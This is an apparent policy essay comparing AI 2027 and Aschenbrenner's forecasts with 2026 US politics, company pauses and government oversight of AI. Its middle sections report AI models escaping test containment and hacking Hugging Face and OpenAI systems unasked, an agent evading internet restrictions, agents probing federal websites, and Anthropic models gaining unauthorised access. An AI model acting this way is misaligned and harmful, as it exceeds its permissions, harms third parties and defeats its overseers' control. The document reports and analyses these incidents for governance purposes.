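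The most pessimistic well-known study is by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), who examined 1,779 proposed changes in national policy. They found that once they accounted for the wishes of rich people and organised interest groups, the average citizen had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that rich and middle-class Americans agree about most policies, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Even so, the findings suggest that the public would lose on an issue like AI regulation, because most people want more of it but few vote on it, and some of the world's richest companies have a great deal at stake.

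The federal record so far fits that prediction fairly well. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents, including majorities in both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the Fox poll, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Yet the White House's AI policy framework of March 2026 mainly aimed to override state laws, with some federal rules on child safety.

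States have responded more, though unevenly. At least 25 considered bills in 2026 to reduce tax subsidies for data centres, but only eight passed one, according to the think tank CBPP. Maine went furthest and repealed its subsidies completely. Its legislature also voted to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She conceded in her veto message that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given data centres' effects on electricity rates and the environment elsewhere, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislatures.

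Data centres are easier for voters to stop than AI research is. People living near a proposed site know who is building it and which officials can refuse a permit, and they can remove those officials. The harms fall on one area, so neighbours have a reason to organise. The danger from AI research is spread across everyone, the work is mostly secret, and no town council has to approve a new model. In *AI 2027*, the public can't stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4. That is more believable than if the public couldn't stop OpenBrain from building a data centre nearby.

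### Electricity bills or loss of control?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the backlash will become a major force in national politics. He accepts that AI was irrelevant to the 2024 election, but calculates that if AI capabilities keep doubling every four months, the best models in November 2028 will be 250 times more capable than those of spring 2026. He expects voters to turn against AI as it starts to replace them at work, helps criminals hack or make viruses, and lets the government monitor them with data it can buy. He thinks people who have lost their livelihoods won't be reassured to hear that productivity has risen.

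The midterms lend his prediction some support, since AI became a campaign issue two years before his deadline. The number 250 matters less, because a model that scores far higher on tests may still change most people's lives slowly. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure as long as job losses become common. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Nearly three-quarters don't have that worry, so the backlash has plenty of room to grow.

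Even if the backlash grows as large as McGuire expects, it might not slow AI down. He calls a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable, and he thinks Americans won't accept losing their military's technological edge. His proposals include safety tests and help for displaced workers, which would address the backlash, but he also wants a larger lead over China. He worries that if Washington waits, it will respond to a crisis with a hasty policy that harms American competitiveness without protecting the public.

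The opposing case is that the backlash will stay scattered, or will focus on jobs and electricity and have little to do with losing control of AI. Coverage of the ballot measures supports this. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility costs and pollution. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which a research group expects to cost $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a community organiser in El Paso who said rural voters understood that the politicians closing their schools were also giving billions to data centres.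 His complaint is about public spending and could apply to other subsidised projects.

Many people also fear losing control of AI, though the share again depends on the question. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% said somewhat or very. When Ipsos asked in October about several possible risks, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs. A politician could still build a movement on the third who see a high risk of extinction, but so far the voters who have had an effect have mostly acted on more familiar complaints.

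People's reasons for opposing AI affect what a government would have to do to calm them. A company can satisfy some opponents by paying for its own power plant or giving a town a share of the tax revenue. The job training and unemployment insurance in *AI 2027* work in much the same way. These measures address people's complaints about AI's effects on their own lives, but they leave Agent-4 running.

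Public opinion may also change too easily to force politicians to act. In September, after several AI leaders had called for slower progress, Navigator Research found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By early October Trump had hosted a meeting of technology leaders and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. Net favourability rose from −9 to +1 overall, and from −1 to +15 among Republicans. Navigator's survey can't show that Trump caused the change, and most people had heard little or nothing about the meeting. But if Republicans take their view of AI from a president who favours the industry, their opinion won't restrain him much. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) already found a wide gap between the parties in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of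 AI very serious.

### What the scenarios leave out

The late 2026 entry in *AI 2027* leaves out the midterm elections, and the story treats American politics as a relationship between the White House and one company, OpenBrain. A footnote lists overriding state laws as one way the White House could help OpenBrain. In the real 2026, opponents of AI won most often at the state and local level.

AI 2027 also gives organised groups little to do. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but the president already supports the company. Unions, environmental groups and residents' associations don't appear at this point. They would care less about Agent-4 than about noise or water, but they could still delay it. Courts could too, because a judge doesn't need to understand AI to suspend a building permit. Elsewhere, AI 2027 says there would be "a huge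 political and legal nightmare" if rival chief executives resisted having their data centres taken, but it then assumes that the government can win them over.

Construction delays would limit OpenBrain's supply of computing power, which is already too small for its research. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. A single site now under construction in Texas, Nexus Hubbard, would draw 6.4 gigawatts, mostly to serve Anthropic. In *AI 2027*, the whole country adds a little over 5 gigawatts for AI in 2025. If Texas stopped a few projects of this size for a year, American companies could lose more computing power than they would under many proposed AI regulations.

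Aschenbrenner's forecast is more vulnerable to public opposition than *AI 2027* is, because the Project needs huge new data centres and power plants, and people would live near them. He expects officials to remove obstacles to building them in the name of national security. They might try, but a president who built data centres by overriding 40 local votes would give opponents a much stronger campaign issue than they had in 2026.

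*AI 2027* needs less new construction because it gets more computing power mainly by moving what already exists. In the slowdown ending, the forced sale of rivals' computing power more than doubles OpenBrain's share without anyone building a data centre. Neither local voters nor the governor of Texas would have a say in that sale.

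## When real alarms have come, have officials and companies put the race first?

Voters in *AI 2027* have no say over what OpenBrain does inside its data centres, so ten committee members decide whether to continue. In the race ending, they hear that Agent-4 may be misaligned and carry on. Real companies and officials faced several smaller alarms in 2026, and only some of them carried on as the committee did. OpenAI twice halted training on some of its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed training its next one, though no official had ordered either company to stop. President Trump refused to slow down because America was ahead of China, and the US government set no binding limit on what companies may build.

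The table puts the same questions to four cases.

| Case | What happened | Who learned of it, and when | Who acted | Did anyone invoke China? | Did development slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, spring and summer 2026 | Anthropic built a model with strong hacking ability | Anthropic, before it released a safer version in June | Anthropic; federal agencies expanded voluntary testing | Yes, as the reason for the government's earlier hands-off policy | The release was more cautious; development continued |
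| Hugging Face and Astra, July and August | OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during tests; a coming model looked dangerous | OpenAI, then the public in July | OpenAI | Not in OpenAI's announcement | Yes, with a two-week pause in some training |
| Internet access, September | An OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet | OpenAI; the public several days later | OpenAI | Yes, Trump did, to reject a slowdown | Yes, for 11 days |
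| Anthropic's delay, November | No incident; the company raised its own standards | Anthropic's leaders; the public on 30 November | Anthropic | Yes, its chief executive did, to reject a full pause | Yes, by at least six weeks for one model |

Mythos was the sort of alarm Aschenbrenner expected, about what an AI could help an attacker do. OpenAI's incidents are closer to the leaked memo in *AI 2027*, because its models did things nobody had asked them to do. None of the four was nearly as serious as the memo.

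### OpenAI stops twice

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced to see their full ability. The models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call Critical. It slowed the release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day.

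OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that right after the Hugging Face incident, the company suspended research in which its best models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and much of the other work on Astra were still on hold when the announcement appeared. OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The announcement doesn't mention China.

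Under one of OpenAI's new rules, monitoring software should alert staff within half an hour of finding something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another half hour, they have to pause the activity (Fortune, 2026). People who want to continue therefore have to show that the alarm is false, whereas in *AI 2027* the worried researchers have to persuade the committee that it is real, and ambiguous evidence works against them. But OpenAI's rule applies to a particular training run or test, and nobody has tried it on a model that the whole company depends on.

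The second pause began on 20 September. An agent in a training run had got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet use and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped training, evaluating and giving tools to its most capable models. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

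The public learned of the pause only around 25 September. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had warned the agencies and that no non-public information appeared to have got out. Transluce, an outside evaluator, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. The public didn't have to rely on a leak, but OpenAI still chose when to release most of the information.

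These pauses left some lasting rules behind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. In October, the company ended internet access for frontier models in training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By November, a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

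OpenAI's containment rules could hide warning signs without fixing the problem, as OpenBrain's quick fixes do in the race ending. A model without internet access can't misuse it, so the number of incidents may fall even if the model would still behave badly given the chance. OpenAI says it is also applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether these methods work than whether a model has internet access.

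### Anthropic waits without an incident

Anthropic's delay is a more interesting case for the scenarios because, according to its announcement, no safety or security incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait could grow over time.

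*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of what Anthropic loses by pausing. By his account, only a few months usually separate the top American companies from each other, and their lead over China seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks is therefore between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over another American company. OpenAI is in a much better position than any Chinese company to take advantage. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety work, which may set it back more than the delay.

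Some of this caution is compatible with wanting to win. Better security makes the model weights harder for China to steal, and both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner treat theft as the main way China stays close. A company that delayed only to protect its lead might do much of what Anthropic is doing, but it would have less reason to spend the time on alignment and no obvious reason to wait two weeks before using its best model for research.

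Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants laws that make companies slow down enough to be safe, some coordination with China, and continued American export controls. According to Axios, an Anthropic blog post in June had called for a global pause, so either the company's position has shifted or that summary was too simple. Amodei accepts a delay despite the argument about China that persuades the committee in *AI 2027* to continue, though the argument limits how long he thinks a delay can be.

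### Washington tests models and leaves the limits to companies

The official response to new hacking abilities began before OpenAI's troubles. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. The center tests for national security risks, sometimes in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized fast innovation "without guardrails" to beat China.

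Anthropic had meanwhile built Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. In June it released a safer version, and an Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" than usual. The government offered to inspect models like Mythos, when it could have treated them as weapons and taken charge of them. It is hard to tell how much Mythos itself drove this policy and how much came from the general worry about hacking, which OpenAI's models soon made worse.

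In June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which PPC Land described as reviving a safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. He had been due to sign a draft in late May that gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. He delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, and the final order cut the period to 30 days. In one of the scenarios, a Chinese breakthrough causes this kind of retreat, but here domestic lobbying was apparently enough.

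The order called for a framework for reviewing models, and officials finished it by 1 August. Semafor reported that the reviews were voluntary and that the companies hadn't seen the details before officials briefed them. The White House then decided not to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies still didn't know how long a review would take or exactly which models it covered. Outsiders couldn't know whether a company had passed or what passing meant.

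The government's largest public response came on 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on what he now calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the deal "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026), but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

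Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a little harsh, because outside audits could matter a great deal if auditors publish their findings, and Amodei thinks the accord supports measures much like Anthropic's existing practice of letting in outside evaluators. But a company that signed the accord could resume training the next day without breaking any promise, and OpenAI did resume two days later.

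The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has more control over OpenBrain than the real government took over companies, which it asked to supervise themselves. So officials set aside calls for limits in September, but they also didn't turn the alarm into a state-backed race.

### What Trump and Vance said about China

Trump made the scenarios' argument most clearly. A few days before the accord, he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, and they agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. He then told reporters that America wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Condon quotes him as saying that people who wanted a slowdown were trying "to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected calls for closer cooperation.

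Trump's reasoning is almost the same as the president's in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner hoped the US would use a large lead to make time for safety, but Trump treats the lead as something to protect. He also thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, so his answer doesn't show what he would do if he were frightened.

Vice President JD Vance has spoken more directly about the choice in the scenario. In a podcast interview released on 21 May 2025 (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, 2025), he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control.

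Vance said, "I don't know. That's a good question." He then asked whether China would pause too, and worried that if it didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Douthat's question had already brought up the arms race, so Vance wasn't changing the subject.

Vance's comments in May 2025 are often the only evidence of what a senior American official thinks about the central decision in *AI 2027*, and they are inconclusive. Unlike the president in the story's race ending, he didn't dismiss a pause. He objected to America pausing alone, and a verified agreement with China would answer that objection. But he gave no sign that he would seek one, and because he was undecided, he may well follow the president's lead in a crisis.

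In a later radio interview covered by Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, Vance told Glenn Beck that America was ahead of China and that keeping its dominance was critical for defence. He sounds much more uneasy in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), though mainly about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses. Neither remark is about losing control of AI. A politician with all three views could defend almost any decision about Agent-4.

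### The people asking for binding limits

Several politicians want much more than an accord. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason magazine in November 2026, objects that this ban would cover existing AI.

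Congress hasn't passed the bill. In November Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This version is more likely to appeal to people who use AI every day and don't want to lose it. It is also more relevant to the committee's decision about Agent-4, because a law that already forbade such research would leave the committee with much less to decide.

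Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October while the company was circulating it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

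The court test would probably fail in a case like Agent-4's because the evidence is only circumstantial, and a government lawyer would struggle to prove an imminent catastrophe. Even an accurate, timely warning could fall short of the standard. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed laws based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress wrote those principles into law, the burden of proof could move to the company. But the leaked draft and the later essay differ, which is a reason to judge Anthropic by the text it supports.

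OpenAI asked for limits too. In September, Altman backed slower development and accepted that this would involve a sacrifice (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and prove that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

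*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that their proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be or what evidence would let a company pass it. It also reports OpenAI's view that its pause hurt it competitively, and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. Altman and Amodei are therefore both asking for shared rules that would make it less risky for their own companies to hold back. Such rules could also suit companies that are already ahead, because a limit that stops everyone at the frontier keeps smaller rivals from passing them. This doesn't make the request insincere, but a chief executive gives up almost nothing by signing an essay, so the delayed training run is better evidence of a company's priorities.

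British Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke on the same day as the two American companies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, incident reports and independent checks.

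Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for a law in September. He is plainly alarmed and isn't trying to win a race with China, but he still wants others to move first. Countries far behind the leaders have little AI development to stop, so a British law might not change much. But Burnham could point to it when asking other governments to do the same.

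### Were these alarms too small to test the pattern?

Arguably, none of this tells us much about October 2027 in the scenario. Nobody died, and the agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents probed reported no serious harm. The problems also had partial engineering solutions, such as stronger isolation and more monitoring. A company that discovers its models can get out of the test environment has a commercial reason to fix it. OpenAI's own research systems were among those affected in July.

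The pauses also gave up far less progress than a pause would in the story. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, so a two-week pause would lose about three and a half weeks of progress at the pace of humans working without AI. In the story, Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so the same pause would lose about two years. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is roughly thirtyfold. A rival that kept going could therefore gain far more during a two-week pause in the story.

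OpenAI's rivals may not have been able to take much advantage of its pauses in 2026. Several other companies had disclosed incidents, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. A company is less afraid to stop when its competitors are having similar trouble. The pauses didn't obviously slow the whole field either. By the end of November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the *AI 2027* team thought AI-driven acceleration was ahead of its scenario.

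This makes 2026 a weak test of behaviour under extreme pressure, but there is fairly good evidence on the scenarios' claims about ordinary competitive pressure. The *AI 2027* team had found that most people at the leading companies didn't expect to need to slow down, but by September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly asked for a slowdown. Two companies a few months apart also accepted delays, unlike the three rivals in *Compete for Control*, and Anthropic did so without an incident forcing it to.

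I would not want to push this reading too far, a reader might say, given who decided when the pauses ended.

OpenAI decided when its training was safe enough to resume, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its new standard has been reached. No outsider could have made either pause longer. Both delays were short, and neither company is known to have lost its place in the race as a result. They show that companies will give up a little time for safety, but not how much they would give up.

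Anthropic's delay could soon provide a better test of whether companies put the race first. If the model's alignment still falls short in January and OpenAI has just released something better, Anthropic will have to choose between its alignment standard and its competitive position. A second postponement would count heavily against the idea that companies always put competition first. If Anthropic instead relaxed the standard, it would be doing what NeuroMorph does with its retrained model in *Compete for Control*.

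The evidence on governments is less encouraging. Trump had public concern, recent incidents and two chief executives asking for a slower pace, and he still chose voluntary promises. A bigger scare might change his mind, but he already had an unusually easy opportunity to set limits, since the companies that would have had to obey them were asking for some.

### Why a committee of ten is a poor model

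*AI 2027* has a single group vote on the whole decision. This makes the story easy to follow, but nobody held such a vote in 2026. OpenAI's leaders could stop OpenAI without agreement from Trump or Anthropic, but they couldn't stop anyone else.

Restraint is therefore easier to start than the committee suggests, because a single cautious company can pause even if most of the industry and the White House want to continue. But it is also harder to extend. Even if most people across companies, Congress and foreign governments are worried, they may achieve nothing binding, because they never vote together. If the ten committee members had each controlled a separate company or agency, a 6–4 split would have produced six partial slowdowns and four projects at full speed.

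The real disagreements also don't simply set companies against the government. In 2026 Altman and Amodei asked for limits and the president resisted them, the reverse of what happens in the race ending. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department expanded its testing, and Sacks helped weaken the June order. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its AI. Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, three aims that partly conflict. An official can support testing for the public's sake in May, then oppose a longer review for the sake of innovation a few weeks later.

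Individuals also take mixed positions. Amodei argues against a pause but delays his own model, and Trump agrees to share warnings with Xi but then promises not to slow down. A vote for or against continuing would hide most of this. Many of the important choices in 2026 were about how long to wait, which work to stop and who could check, and people who disagreed about China could still agree on some of them.

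Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that the committee reasonably simplifies their story, since OpenBrain has no close American rival. Events could still come to resemble that story if one company pulled far ahead or the government merged several. While several companies remain within months of each other, *Compete for Control* is the better guide. Even there, one president ends up deciding for everyone, which no American official has yet had the legal power or the wish to do.

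## Would the US government take control of AI companies?

By December 2026 the US government had not taken over any AI company. It tests new models by agreement, buys AI for its armed forces, and has tried to shut Anthropic out of its supply chain for refusing the government's terms. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both predict that the government will go much further. It still might, but officials have so far preferred to buy AI, persuade companies or punish them, and in their biggest dispute with an AI company they wanted fewer limits on AI.

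The most careful estimate of the odds comes from *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that makes a leading team's algorithmic research ten times faster, assuming that someone builds it in America by 2035. They were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%, and talking to each other barely changed their minds.

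The workshop counted a project as government-led only if the state decides when training starts and stops, and gets the finished model to use as it likes. By this standard, the two main texts disagree on whether the government leads. Aschenbrenner's Project would probably qualify, but in *AI 2027* a private company, OpenBrain, reaches a tenfold speed-up in June 2027, four months before the Oversight Committee exists.

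### From contract terms to a single project

Government control comes in degrees.

| Form of control | What the state gains | What the company keeps | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security terms in a contract | A say over staff, buildings and networks | Ownership, products and research plans | The company can turn down the contract |
| Government shareholding | Part of the profits, perhaps a board seat | Day-to-day management | The price, or objections from other shareholders |
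| Joint committee | Votes on which models the company uses | Seats on the committee, and its business | Protests by employees the company still needs |
| DPA orders on computing power | A say over who can train large models | Its other products | Lawsuits and the cost of compensation |
| Single central project | Decisions about training, and the finished model | Often its profits and later civilian products | Congress's budget, and researchers who won't join |

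In *AI 2027*, security requirements change who works at OpenBrain. After China steals Agent-2, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. In May 2027 the defence contract starts to require security clearances for everyone who works on the models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their jobs or their influence, and so do employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain therefore loses some of the people most likely to report a dangerous model. By August the government is wiretapping employees, which catches the last Chinese spy.

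In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, officials get votes on the AI models through a joint committee. After the merger, it has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Members can also read the records of each other's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. These rules are sensible protections against a coup, but they don't limit how fast the project goes.

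Neither main text considers the government owning shares in AI companies. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that senior Trump administration officials had talked about acquiring stakes in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman had floated OpenAI giving the government shares voluntarily. A stake would let the public share in the profits. It would also give the government a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly.

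Aschenbrenner's central project would give companies a larger role than its comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests. In a footnote to *IV. The Project*, he calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. AI companies might run much of The Project themselves, whereas companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a complete one. He also expects AI companies to sell civilian products later, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

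The workshop's participants also thought cooperation more likely than force. They gave 14% to a government-led group of laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalising a company partway through the work and 3% to legally compelling a company to build the system. The last two routes, which are coercive, make up about a fifth of the 34%. The participants' main reason was that the government would want to draw on private-sector talent, which is hard to do by force.

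### How the DPA moves computing power

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to make five trailing rivals sell computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share to 50%. The remaining American 20% stays where it is because it is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

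The order doesn't give America any more chips, so the country still has seven times China's computing power. But OpenBrain's own computing power grows from twice China's total to five times, which matters because its research depends on running huge numbers of experiments. But America gives up five other projects, any of which might have found a safer design or caught a mistake that OpenBrain missed.

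The act gives the president some of the power this would take. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains that the president can compel companies to accept national defence contracts and can control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. A president might therefore be able to buy up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalisation, though the companies would stay in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse says the act, read literally, appears to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

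The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and computing power would be extremely expensive in the middle of an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* avoids this problem in a footnote by having the rivals accept token payments and not sue. Courts could also block a takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority from Congress to do so. A president who relied on the DPA would have a stronger case than Truman, who did not use it. But judges would still have to decide whether Congress intended a law about defence supplies to let a president shut down five companies' research.

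### Aschenbrenner's political predictions so far

Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading companies would merge, Congress would spend trillions, democracies would form a coalition and the core researchers would move to a secure site. None of this had happened by December 2026. He could still be right, because his deadline runs to 2028. But he expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, so preparations should be visible by now.

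The AI companies are still rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proposals for slowing down on the same day in November. Most of the money for AI is also private. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the largest American scheme, Stargate, as a four-year plan to invest $500 billion, led by companies including OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Congress's main contribution to chip-making was still the $50 billion it approved in 2022, one-twentieth of $1 trillion.

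The coalition of democracies has so far been the least accurate part of Aschenbrenner's scenario. In *IV. The Project*, he hoped for something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and America pooled their nuclear research. He wanted Britain for DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain. He also asked, expecting the answer no, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 the American government was making separate deals with individual countries, and a Stargate site that could eventually draw five gigawatts was under construction in the United Arab Emirates.

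The government has come closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast in the language it uses for its programmes. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission, which *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes as using explicit Manhattan Project language. The order put the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed, to work on speeding up science with AI, but it left the race to build superintelligence to the companies. The White House also talks about AI as a race. Its annual economic report, in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes Trump's remark that "America is the country that started the AI race" and reviews what he has done to keep the country ahead.

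Defence contracts have also grown, as both main texts expected. Anthropic signed one for $200 million, and its model Claude was the first the government approved for classified networks. The contract is small compared with Stargate's $500 billion, and a company could give it up without going bankrupt. The consequences of Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon over the contract mattered more than the money.

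### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers, but still banned them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defence), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

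The government went far beyond cancelling a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Hegseth had reportedly warned that he could use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms, but he excluded the company instead. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

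Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had issued designations against it under two laws. In August the judge in California set aside one designation and called the government's evidence "slim". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The designation in that case rested on a 2018 supply-chain law that Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes as rarely used.

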